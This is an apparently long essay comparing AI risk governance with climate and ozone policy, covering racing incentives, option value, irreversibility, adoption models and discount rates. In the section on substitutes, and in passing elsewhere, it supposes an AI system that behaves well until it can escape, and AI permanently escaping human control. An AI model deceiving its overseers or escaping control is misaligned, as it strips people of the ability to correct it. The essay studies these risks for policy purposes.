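Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, proposes a body modelled on the IPCC, sponsored by the United Nations and independent of companies and individual governments. It would publish an assessment perhaps every six months. Chatonsky, who invests in AI companies and advises them, considers the IPCC the most successful institutional response to a complex global risk. But 27 years passed between the IPCC's creation and the Paris Agreement. A scientific panel can speed up recognition of a risk, and regular assessments such as the one by Bengio and colleagues already do this to some extent for AI. A panel does much less to shorten the stage that took longest for climate change, in which governments that broadly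 accepted the science argued over who should bear the cost.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate action, warns that AI safety advocates may neglect ways of making society more resilient, as climate campaigners did. For years, those campaigners treated adaptation to a warmer climate as an admission of defeat, so flood defences and similar measures arrived late and underfunded. The essay cites researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research group, who argue that controlling which systems developers build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Resilience can also come sooner, because a country can protect its hospitals or power grid without waiting for an agreement with its rivals. It would help against cyberattacks or engineered diseases from which society could recover, but much less against an AI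 system that had permanently escaped control.

The essay also warns against dismissing China. China refused binding climate targets for years and contributed to the collapse of the 2009 Copenhagen summit, but it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. A country that obstructs an agreement may later supply what makes one possible. But China's change took about fifteen years and came with a large export industry, and restraint in AI development offers no obvious equivalent to that industry.

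### Few decisive actors

Billions of people and businesses emit greenhouse gases, but according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, only a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states matter for AI, at least for now. That should make negotiation easier, because fewer parties need to sign and inspectors have fewer sites to watch.

However, each of those parties matters more. The effect of climate action is the sum of everyone's efforts. If a country responsible for 10% of emissions refuses to join, the others can still deal with the other 90%. With AI, a single developer could cause a loss of control even if all the others held back. An agreement that covers 90% of advanced AI development might therefore remove much less than 90% of the risk, especially if the remaining developers catch up with the leaders.

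The number of parties could also grow, because cheaper computing and better algorithms will allow more groups to build systems that only the leading companies can build today. If AI negotiators wait, they may therefore lose the advantage of a small group of signatories, which climate negotiators never had.

### Measuring the danger and the progress

Scientists can measure global temperature in degrees and atmospheric ozone in Dobson units, both standard across countries, but they have no instrument for measuring how close an AI system is to escaping control. Chatonsky calls climate change legible in a way that AI is not, because it has decades of mature science and a settled vocabulary for what to do about it. Second Thoughts adds that success is hard to see with AI. Climate campaigners can point to new wind farms, whereas AI safety workers may have only another year without a catastrophe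 to point to.

People can misread even good measurements if they lack a theory to interpret them. The ozone hole of 2025 was the fifth smallest since 1992, as Axios reports, and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. Anyone who judged the Montreal Protocol by those two years alone would have concluded that it had stopped working. Atmospheric scientists avoided this mistake because they could attribute the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of cold winds around Antarctica. AI researchers have no comparable theory for determining whether a year without serious incidents was due to good safeguards, luck or systems that were not yet dangerous.

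Computing power is a partial exception. Training an advanced system requires many specialised chips, which inspectors can count more easily than they can judge what a system can do. An agreement could limit computing power without measuring the danger itself, much as the Montreal Protocol limited the production of ozone-depleting chemicals. But the limit would need regular revision as algorithms improve.

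### Who gains, and whether there is a substitute

Restraining AI would require far less construction than climate action. Second Thoughts contrasts the trillions of dollars needed to rebuild the energy system with the comparatively trivial cost of AI safety measures. That comparison covers only direct spending. It leaves out the medicines, income and military power that a country might give up by slowing AI development, and those losses are the main reason for reluctance. Second Thoughts also notes that delay often helps with AI but hurts with climate change, where slow permitting now holds up more clean projects than dirty ones.

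Customers do not care whether their electricity comes from coal or the sun, so once solar power became cheap, they could keep nearly all the benefits of electricity without the pollution. Companies could replace CFCs for the same reason. This is a better way to contrast these cases with AI than the remark in *Notes from the other existential risk* that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer. That remark understates what people gained from coal and oil, which heated homes and moved most of the world's goods.

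AI may have no such replacement, because the general ability that makes a system valuable may also make it dangerous. Second Thoughts doubts that safe AI will ever be economically superior to unsafe AI. Safety has some commercial value, since few businesses will pay for a system that deletes their files. But the market rewards developers for fixing faults that customers notice, and a system that behaved well until it had a chance to escape would sell just as well as a safe one. Developers could offer narrower systems for particular jobs, such as predicting protein shapes. These would keep some of AI's benefits and avoid some of the risk, but not all customers would accept them in place of a more general system.

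The industry's attitude is more favourable with AI than it was with climate change. Many AI researchers openly worry about their own products, whereas for decades few people in the fossil fuel business acknowledged a climate problem. Chatonsky notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority and continued to lead the company "most aggressively pushing the frontier". The industry's acceptance of the danger can shorten the time it takes to recognise the problem, but companies still face pressure to compete.

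### What can be undone

Ozone-depleting chemicals leave the air by themselves once emissions stop. Reversing warming is much harder. According to Mail & Guardian, UNEP estimates that bringing temperatures back to 1.5 degrees this century would require removing and permanently storing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2, or eight years of emissions at the 2024 level. UNEP is unsure whether anyone can do this at that scale. Some damage, such as the loss of an ice sheet, would last for many generations even if CO2 levels fell.

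A permanent loss of control over AI would be irreversible in a stronger sense, because it would also remove people's ability to try again. But the measures against it are easier to reverse than most climate measures. A government that closes its coal mines and builds a new electricity grid cannot recover the money if the danger turns out to be smaller than expected. If it pauses a training run, it can restart the run later on the same chips, though it will have lost time and perhaps its lead over a rival.

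### A prize for the winner

The case against comparing AI to climate change rests mainly on rivalry. In the blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change*, act65 (2025) argues that most global problems get easier to solve as the damage mounts, but that competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks, does not get easier to solve. The post ranks the outcomes for each side from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), and the table gives the ranks for one side.

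| Own choice | If the other side holds back | If the other side does not |
|---|---|---|
| Climate, long run: cut emissions | 4 | 1 |
| Climate, long run: keep polluting | 3 | 2 |
| AGI: hold back | 3 | 1 |
| AGI: race | 4 | 2 |

In the long-run climate case, a country does best by cutting emissions if it expects others to cut theirs, because a stable climate is worth more than the savings from polluting. It keeps polluting only if it expects others to do so. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and the main obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust. The AGI case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing gives the better result whatever the other side does. A side that races gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both sides therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had held back.

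act65 gives three reasons why time does not help. Pollution and overfishing destroy what everyone depends on, but AI becomes no less valuable as people develop it. Countries can respond to each other's climate policies over many years, whereas the first to build AGI might win for good. And a collapsing fishery is visible to everyone, while one AI developer cannot easily see how far ahead another is or how carefully it works. The belief in an absolute prize does not have to be true to have this effect, as long as the people deciding whether to race hold it.

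This argument is weakest on climate change. Damage has mounted for decades, but countries still do not cooperate reliably, and the United States has left the Paris Agreement with warming at about 1.4°C. A country that pollutes keeps all the savings and passes most of the harm to others, so its incentive to pollute does not necessarily weaken as the planet warms. Cheap clean energy probably did more than the damage to change that incentive, because it lowered the cost of cutting emissions even for governments that cared little about the climate. If so, AI is a harder problem than climate change largely because it has no cheap substitute, and waiting for damage to make countries cooperate would be a poor plan for either problem.

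The prize may also be an illusion, as act65 acknowledges. A side that races may lose control of what it builds, and racing leaves less time to prevent this. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ranks are amounts and that a side racing alone loses control with probability p, which gives it the worst outcome. Racing is then worth

4 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 4 − 3p,

which is less than the 3 it would get from holding back as soon as p exceeds one third. Above that level, a side that trusts its rival would rather hold back, and the game begins to resemble the climate case. But each side acts on its own estimate of p. A government that thinks the chance of losing control is 10% would value racing at 3.7 and would race, even if the true chance were 50%. Evidence about how often advanced systems evade their developers' control could therefore change the game in a way that further evidence of military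 or economic benefits would not.

Nuclear weapons offered a great strategic advantage and risked catastrophe, yet rival states agreed to limit them. Second Thoughts suggests that nuclear restrictions may be a better model for AI than climate policy, because safe AI is unlikely to outcompete unsafe AI the way many clean technologies now outcompete polluting ones. act65 considers AGI a harder problem than nuclear weapons. The threat of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, but a country might have no answer to a rival that already controlled a far more capable AI. Countries can detect each other's nuclear tests from a distance, whereas training runs are harder to detect because they take place inside data centres. Nuclear rivals also had decades to build the treaties and channels of communication that limited their competition.

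## Acting now or waiting to learn more

Planners who don't know when a danger will become irreversible can respond at once or wait for better evidence. If they respond at once, they may spend heavily on a danger that turns out not to exist, but if they wait, they may get that evidence too late to act on it. Economists began to study this choice in the 1970s, when the irreversible harm they considered was the loss of a forest or a wild valley.

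### The value of keeping a choice open

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the road brings a net gain of 100 if people later care little about the forest, which has a 60% chance, and a net loss of 100 if they care a great deal, which has a 40% chance. The average result is a gain of 20, so a planner who looks only at averages builds the road.

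A planner who waits a year loses 5 from delayed traffic but learns which case is true, and so builds only in the good case. The expected gain is 0.6 × 100 − 5 = 55, which is 35 more than the expected gain from building now. This difference is the option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It exists because nobody can restore an old forest. Henry proved more generally that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

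In the same year, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached a similar conclusion about developing wild land. In its account of cost-benefit analysis, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, names three conditions for this kind of value: the outcome must be uncertain, the action must be irreversible, and there must be a chance to learn more. If there is no chance to learn more, delay has drawbacks and no benefit.

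*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours caution in more situations than economists had recognised, but not in all. The effect can fail when people are very unwilling to consume less in one year in return for more in another.

### Prevention is hard to undo too

The argument so far favours protecting whatever could be lost for good, but money spent on protection may be just as hard to recover. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) observes that a firm usually cannot recover the money it invests but can often delay investing, which gives it a reason to wait for news about prices and costs. The same applies to a government deciding whether to replace its coal plants.

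Pindyck applied this reasoning to environmental policy in 2000. Irreversible damage is a reason to act early, spending that cannot be recovered is a reason to wait, and which reason is stronger depends on the parameter values. The economist Charles Kolstad had found in 1996 that the irreversibility of spending mattered more in his model of greenhouse gas control. Later policymakers can compensate for earlier emissions by emitting less themselves, so those emissions constrain them only if compensating would require emissions below zero.

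That possibility seemed remote in the 1990s, but returning to 1.5 degrees of warming this century would now require removing CO2 from the air on a large scale. The constraint Kolstad thought unlikely to matter has begun to matter, although his reasoning was sound.

### A worked example

An illustrative case combines both kinds of irreversibility. Acting now costs 10. The risk is real with probability 0.1, and if it is real and nobody prevents it, the damage is 500. Planners who wait may still get a warning in time to use a late remedy, which costs 30. Call the chance of a timely warning q. Waiting costs nothing if the risk is not real, so its expected cost is

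0.1 × [30q + 500(1 − q)] = 3q + 50(1 − q) = 50 − 47q.

The expected loss from waiting is less than 10 only if q, the chance of a timely warning, is greater than 40/47, or about 0.85. Waiting is therefore better only when planners can be fairly sure of a timely warning, even though there is a 90% chance that the risk is not real and early action would waste the whole 10.

A warning is timely only if the late remedy can take effect before the point of no return. Suppose the remedy takes ten years and the point of no return is equally likely to come anywhere between 8 and 20 years from now. If the warning came tomorrow, q, the probability that it is timely, would be 10/12, or 0.83, and waiting would already be slightly worse than acting. If the warning took three years to arrive, q would drop to 7/12, or 0.58, and the expected loss from waiting would be about 22.6. A society that responds slowly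 therefore has to act on weaker evidence than one that responds quickly.

The result also depends on how much of the cost of early action planners can recover. If they could get back 6 of the 10 after learning that the risk was not real, acting would cost 10 − 0.9 × 6 = 4.6 on average, and waiting would be better only if q exceeded 0.97. Planners could recover a larger share of the cost of pausing a training run than of building a new electricity grid, unless the main loss from the pause is a lead over a rival.

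### When the worst case dominates

The example fixes the damage at 500, but the damage from a catastrophe nobody has experienced is very uncertain. A probability distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing 100, a 0.5% chance of losing 200, a 0.25% chance of losing 400, and so on. Each outcome adds 1 to the expected loss, so the total grows without limit as worse outcomes are included. If each doubling of the loss cut the probability to a quarter instead of a half, the outcomes would add 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total would never exceed 2.

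The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that climate damage has a fat tail. Scientists have little data on how strongly the planet responds to CO2, and none on how an economy copes with extreme heat. He guessed very roughly at a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10 degrees and a 1% chance above 20. He also assumed that each further loss does more harm as people approach having nothing. Under these assumptions he proved what he called a dismal theorem, which implies that society should give up an unlimited amount today to make the future slightly safer. Nobody can follow that advice literally, so in practice an economist has to put some finite value on the survival of civilisation, and the recommended policy depends heavily on that value.

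William Nordhaus, who built one of the best-known economic models of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under special assumptions. If people attached unlimited importance to avoiding total ruin, they would pay almost anything to remove tiny risks such as an asteroid strike, but they don't. He also tried extreme values in his own model and found that catastrophe occurred only when the climate was very sensitive, damage rose steeply and governments failed to respond. If governments saw the worst case developing, they could cut emissions much faster. Weitzman answered that the climate and energy systems change so slowly that a mid-course correction might come too late.

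This part of the dispute between Nordhaus and Weitzman is about q in the worked example. Nordhaus expected society to learn and react in time, and Weitzman doubted it. The answer matters more when the possible damage is larger. If the damage is 5,000 instead of 500, waiting is better only when q exceeds 0.986.

Weitzman put runaway computer systems on a short list of dangers whose worst case might compare with that of climate change. The list shows a limit of his argument, because if several dangers each carry an unlimited expected loss, a government cannot use the theorem to decide which to spend money on. For AI, planners still have to judge which failures are plausible and what would prevent them.

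### When knowledge arrives after control has gone

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described a general dilemma in controlling new technologies. While a technology is new, people can change its course easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time they understand the effects, factories, habits and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

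In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs as examples of products whose inventors meant to help and whose critics made little headway, because the benefits looked large and the harms were easy to dispute. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem. He recommended choosing technologies and policies whose mistakes people could correct cheaply once they discovered them. His advice applies the idea of option value to the design of a technology as well as to the timing of a decision.

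The "evidence dilemma" that Bengio and colleagues describe for AI resembles Collingridge's dilemma, except that a mistaken rule may become entrenched as well as a harmful technology. The first edition of their assessment, in January 2025, mentioned two ways to ease the dilemma. Governments or companies can decide in advance which findings will trigger which safeguards, or they can require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. Deciding in advance raises q by shortening the time between a warning and a response. If developers must prove safety, missing evidence delays them instead of the regulator, but the requirement will also delay some harmless systems.

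### Slower adoption while society learns

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models these ideas in an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows whether the new technology will cause a disaster. If it does, each sector using it suffers damage that increases with the technology's capability, and some sectors cannot switch back.

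A sector should adopt the new technology once

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × (loss if the sector is stuck with it after a disaster),

where μ is the current probability that a disaster lies ahead, λ is the chance per year that it strikes if it does, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming, so μ falls and more sectors pass the test.

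In the numerical example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is one half. Damage in a sector ranges from one to five times its output. By Bayes' rule, μ falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. On the best path, the new technology takes about 40 years to reach every sector if it grows at 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

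A better technology can warrant slower adoption because faster growth makes a possible disaster more damaging. Faster growth also makes the distant future so valuable that delaying adoption by a few years loses little by comparison. Early on, however, the higher output can outweigh both effects. Solving the paper's condition with the same numbers shows the first sectors adopting after about 9 years in the fast case and 18 in the slow one. The extra caution applies to the more dangerous sectors, which wait longest.

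Private firms adopt the technology too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. A tax matched to each sector's risk would correct this, but a government may not know enough to set one. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simpler policy can still help by letting low-risk sectors adopt freely and making the most dangerous ones wait until a set date.

The long delays come from assuming that people learn as time passes, however little they use the technology, and that a disaster leaves some sectors stuck with it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the first assumption by saying that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread, but they acknowledge that people might also learn from early use. They also warn that their results should be interpreted cautiously. Their model assumes that society is indifferent to risk and that damage trades off against output at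 a fixed rate, which makes it a poor guide to human extinction.

### Learning by deployment

If people can discover AI's harms only by using it, they learn nothing about those harms by waiting. Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) drops this assumption for AI and finds that learning then generally favours faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it.

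In Gans's two-period model, adopting AI brings a benefit, but if AI is harmful, it also causes greater damage. The more widely people adopt AI in the first period, the more likely they are to notice any harm before the second. Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 3, the probability of harm is 0.35, and second-period results count 0.9 times as much as first-period results. Full adoption loses 0.05 on average in the first period, since 1 − 0.35 × 3 = −0.05, but it reveals whether AI is harmful. If people can then abandon harmful AI, they gain an average of 0.9 × 0.65 × 1 = 0.585 in the second period, so full adoption gains 0.535 on average over both periods.

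If people cannot abandon AI, full adoption loses money in both periods. With the same numbers, the best choice is then a trial covering about 46% of possible uses, which is large enough to have a fair chance of revealing harm and small enough to limit the damage people would be stuck with.

Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which researchers find harms by testing AI without deploying it. The table shows how the chance to learn changes the best level of early adoption. A planner is optimistic here if AI looks worth adopting on present evidence, and pessimistic if it does not.

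| How people learn | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By deploying AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| By testing it in a lab | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

The disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman is therefore partly about facts that vary by harm. A laboratory test can show whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon, but not how ten years of AI tutoring will affect students, because students and teachers will change their behaviour in response. Gans mainly has harms of the second kind in mind, along with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, and the case for learning from use is strong for these.

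The argument for learning about AI's harms by using it is much weaker when the harm is an irreversible loss of control. Even in the irreversible version of Gans's model, society survives into the second period and can still decide whether to expand its use of AI. People who had lost control of AI would have learned that it was dangerous but could not act on that knowledge.

Nielsen's history of nuclear weapons includes an example of learning from a test and one of learning by calculation. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb learned from its 1954 test that they had been wrong to assume one form of lithium would not react. The blast was 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, and the fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation. In 1946 physicists had asked whether a thermonuclear explosion could set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all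 life. They had to answer by calculation, because if a test had started such a fire, nobody would have survived to use the result.

### Speed limits that change with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a technology that people learn about both by using it and as time passes. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up the technology, and it cannot scale it back down. The firm may know more than the regulator, and its interests differ from society's. For example, it might keep all the gains but suffer only half the losses. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants, and looks for the rule that does best in the worst case.

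The answer is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the scale it would choose if it were in charge and had only its own information. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes and pays no tax. The regulator resets the cap each period based on what it has learned. An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), proposed a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments.

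The worst case for the regulator is a firm that knows no more than the regulator does. The regulator then cannot improve on its own plan, and the cap holds the firm to that plan or to something at least as good. A firm that knows more may choose to stay below the cap. Society has no reason to object, because a firm that bears only half the losses and still slows down must have seen bad news, and someone who bore all the losses would want to slow down at least as much. The regulator can therefore leave this choice to the firm without finding out what it knows.

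Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the regulator would at some point do better by rewriting any other rule with the same guarantee. A firm that expected the rewrite could exploit it. A rule that the regulator has no reason to rewrite is useful for a danger that may outlast several governments.

The guarantee depends on the regulator's judgement. A regulator who badly underestimates the danger will set the cap too high, and a firm that makes the same mistake will go right up to it. The proof covers one firm under one regulator and assumes the cap is enforced. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that where to set the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them remain open questions.

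They also judge that the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. What people learned is a fair argument for having continued, but the absence of harm is weaker evidence. In the worked example, planners who wait suffer no damage at least nine times out of ten, even when q is so low that waiting is the worse choice.

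### Aliens, Mars and the work to do early

People argued about waiting long before economists modelled it for AI. In a newspaper article in May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superior alien civilisation sending a message saying it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote that humanity would hardly tell the aliens to call when they got here, yet this was more or less how it was treating AI. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, took the opposite view. He said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars.

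Each comparison assumes its own conclusion. The aliens have announced their visit, so the risk has a probability of 1. In the worked example, acting now is then better whatever q is, because early action costs 10 and even a successful late remedy costs 30. Settlers would see overcrowding on Mars build up over decades, so q would be close to 1, and acting now would be worthwhile only if the probability of the problem were above one third. AI does not closely resemble either case, because both the danger and the warning are uncertain. If q is 0.5, acting now is better whenever the probability of the danger is above about 4%.

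Russell later objected that the Mars comparison left out what people were actually doing. He suggested that their work was more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe there. Ng's view that the danger was distant also now looks wrong, judging by the early dates in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. But Ng also argued that nobody in 2015 could do useful work on the danger. That claim is harder to dismiss, since few people then expected the leading systems to be chatbots trained on text.

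The philosopher Toby Ord wrote a 2014 essay on when to do work that reduces existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. He argued that work on the details of a danger is usually better done late, when people can see what form the danger takes. He used the term "nearsightedness" for the difficulty of seeing this in advance. Other work is better done early, including choosing a general direction before it becomes hard to change, acquiring skills, and recruiting people who will work on the problem later. Research that requires many sequential steps should also start early, because extra staff cannot complete the tenth step before the ninth.

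*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes the same conflict within AI safety research, where later work may be more productive but leaves earlier systems less protected. Ord's advice also depends on how much time is left. A ten-year training programme makes sense if the danger is thirty years away, but it makes very little sense if the danger is three years away.

Ord's distinction suggests a choice that the worked example left out, which is to prepare now and decide later. Suppose q is 0.7, so that waiting costs 17.1 and acting now costs 10. Suppose also that planners can spend 2 on preparation, such as training inspectors and developing devices to verify what AI chips are doing, and that this raises q to 0.95. The total expected cost is then

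2 + 50 − 47 × 0.95 = 7.35,

which is lower than the cost of either acting in full or simply waiting. But the preparation has to make a large difference. If it raises q to less than about 0.89, full action at once is still cheaper.

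## Costs now, benefits for later generations

The worked example of acting or waiting compared a cost of 10 today with a possible loss of 500 later, and counted both at full value. Economists usually reduce the later amount by a yearly percentage called the discount rate, and the choice of rate can reverse the advice. Suppose the loss would come in fifty years and no late remedy existed. At a rate of 1.4%, the loss counts as about 250 today, so a 10% chance of it counts as 25, and spending 10 to prevent it makes sense. At 5.5%, the loss counts as about 34 and the same chance as 3.4, so the spending looks wasteful. Both rates come from a dispute over climate policy.

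### The Ramsey rule

In 1928 Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, worked out how much of its income a nation should save. Economists take from his work a rule for the discount rate r:

r = δ + ηg

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the rate at which a planner discounts people's well-being only because it comes later. If δ is 1.5% a year, suffering a century from now counts less than a quarter as much as the same suffering today, even if the victims are equally poor.

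The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η (eta) describes how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. An extra dollar does half as much good for someone twice as rich if η is 1, and a quarter as much if η is 2. The product ηg discounts future money because the people who receive it will probably be richer. A planner who thinks all generations matter equally can set δ to zero and still discount future money at several per cent a year.

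Drupp (2015) describes the rule as the field's standard tool and notes that the best-known disagreements about discounting have been about its terms.

### Stern and Nordhaus

The *Stern Review*, which the economist Nicholas Stern wrote for the British government in 2006, called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. Nordhaus replied in *The "Stern Review" on the Economics of Climate Change* (2006) that this advice depended decisively on a discount rate near zero and would not hold under different assumptions. The table shows the values usually associated with each side and what 100 dollars of damage a century from now is worth today at each rate. The third row combines Nordhaus's other values with Stern's δ.

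| | δ | η | g | r | Value today of $100 in a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $25 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $0.47 |
| Nordhaus with Stern's δ | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $1.80 |

Stern would therefore spend about 53 times as much as Nordhaus to prevent the same damage. δ accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between their discount rates, although people often describe the disagreement as one about the moral standing of future generations. The rest comes from different assumptions about how rich later generations will be and how much less an extra dollar matters to richer people.

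The argument for a near-zero δ is that the date of someone's birth has no moral importance. Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to value later enjoyments less than earlier ones. Stern kept δ slightly above zero only because humanity might not survive to enjoy the benefits. His rate of 0.1% a year implies an almost 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century.

Nordhaus started from the returns investors earn. If capital returns 5.5% a year, one dollar grows to about 211 dollars in a century. A government that spends the dollar to prevent 100 dollars of damage a century from now leaves its descendants poorer than if it had invested the dollar and left them the proceeds. On this view, δ and η must together fit observed returns, so they can't be chosen freely on moral grounds.

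This reply works only if somebody invests the money and the proceeds reach the people who suffer the damage. No such fund exists for the victims of climate change, and money could not compensate for some kinds of damage. Market rates also reflect how living people trade off years within their own lives. People who are not yet born cannot lend or borrow, so their interests do not directly affect the rate.

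Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, defend a positive δ without relying on markets. They complain that Stern ignored agent-relative ethics, which allows people to care more about those close to them. This view goes back to David Hume and probably matches what most of the public feels, but it does not support a constant yearly rate. Most people care much more about their children than about their descendants in 2200, but hardly distinguish between descendants in 2200 and those in 2230.

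A planner who can't decide between the two rates should average the present values they give, not the rates themselves. If each rate has an equal chance of being right, the damage is worth the average of $25 and $0.47, or about $12.70. That corresponds to a rate of only 2.1%, well below the 3.45% average of the two rates. Over long periods, the average value depends mostly on the lower rate because the higher one adds almost nothing to it.

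Experts have since converged on a similar figure. Drupp and his co-authors surveyed more than 200 economists who had published on discounting. The median long-term rate they recommended was 2%, and over three quarters found that rate acceptable. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, surveyed philosophers and found strong support for 2% among them too. At that rate, the 100 dollars of damage is worth about 14 dollars today, much closer to Stern's answer than to Nordhaus's. When Nesje and colleagues used the experts' views on the separate terms in an updated version of Nordhaus's climate model, the recommended policy was consistent with the United Nations climate targets. The two professions agree more on the number than on the reasons for it, because they differ over how ethics should enter the calculation.

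### When the danger is close

The choice of discount rate matters much less over short periods. A hundred dollars of damage five years away is worth 93 dollars today at Stern's rate and 77 at Nordhaus's. At ten years the values are 87 and 59. If an AI catastrophe is that close, uncertainty about its probability will matter far more to a decision than the discount rate.

However, a catastrophe can keep causing harm long after it happens. Suppose an irreversible loss of control caused the same loss every year forever. Losses more than fifty years after the event would make up about half of the discounted total at Stern's rate, but only about 7% at Nordhaus's. A planner using Nordhaus's rate may still want to prevent the catastrophe, but almost entirely for the sake of people already alive and their children.

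The Ramsey rule is also least reliable in this case. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that future people will probably be much richer than people today as long as growth continues at its historical rate. A catastrophe could end that growth. If consumption per person fell by 1% a year, a planner with δ at 0.1% and η at 2 would get

0.1% + 2 × (−1%) = −1.9%,

a negative discount rate, so a dollar saved for those people would count for more than a dollar today.

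Even if the catastrophe is near, people born after it could lose everything, and they cannot vote on whether to run the risk. Calculations that count only people alive today, such as one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how long to delay advanced AI, leave out this loss by design.

Philosophers disagree about how to count the loss to later generations if the catastrophe is extinction. Some hold that future people would be deprived of nothing, since they would never exist. Others think the loss of all those lives would be the worst part of the disaster. The disagreement matters less if humanity survives but loses control over its future to AI, because later generations would then exist and have to live with the result.

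### Three experiments on cooperating with the future

Discount rates describe how planners should weigh the future. Experimenters have tried to observe how groups actually weigh it when real money is at stake.

*Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013) studied delayed rewards. Participants played in groups of six, and each received €40. Over ten rounds, they chose how much of this to pay into a common fund for advertisements about climate change, and they kept the rest. If a group paid in €120, every member received another €45. If it fell short, members had a 90% chance of losing that reward. Players would finish with €65 each if their group split the €120 equally, and with an average of €44.50 each if nobody paid.

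The researchers then varied when the €45 arrived and who got it. *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (Max Planck Society, 2013) reports the results.

| What happened to the reward | Groups that reached €120 | Average paid in |
|---|---|---|
| Players received it the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| Players received it seven weeks later | 4 of 10 | €83 |
| Researchers spent it on planting oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

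With only ten groups in each of the first two conditions, the drop from seven successes to four could easily be chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the failure of all eleven groups in the third condition. But planting oaks both delayed the benefit by decades and gave it to other people, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of impatience from that of indifference to strangers.

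Participants in the oak tree condition gained nothing personally by reaching the target, yet they gave an average of €9.50 each, almost a quarter of their money. Manfred Milinski, who led the team, called the result "a disaster". Jacquet (2013), in *Delayed gratification hurts climate change cooperation*, was more hopeful, noting that one oak group had reached €116 and that the players were anonymous, with no way to reward or punish one another. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues later found, in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, that the effect was weaker when people had first thought about the legacy they would leave.

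*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested whether a different way of deciding would help. In its Intergenerational Goods Game, a generation of five people shares a pool of 100 units, and each person can take up to 20. If together they take no more than 50, the pool refills for the next generation. If they take more, every later generation gets nothing. After each generation there is an 80% chance of another. Taking less never benefits the player who does it, because only later generations gain and they cannot return the favour.

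When players decided individually, 68% took 10 units or fewer, a fair share. But only 4 of the 18 pools that went on to a second generation were still full, and none was full by the fourth. A greedy minority had emptied most of them. In another condition, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and all five received the median of the five votes. All 20 pools then stayed full for as long as the games lasted.

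Simple arithmetic explains most of the difference. If each player has a 68% chance of cooperating and one defector is enough to empty the pool, a group of five succeeds with probability 0.68⁵, or about 15%. Under median voting, the group needs only three cooperators, and the chance of getting at least three is about 81%. The vote also reassured people who were willing to cooperate but feared that others would make their sacrifice pointless. The share of cooperators rose to 88%, which makes a cooperative majority almost certain.

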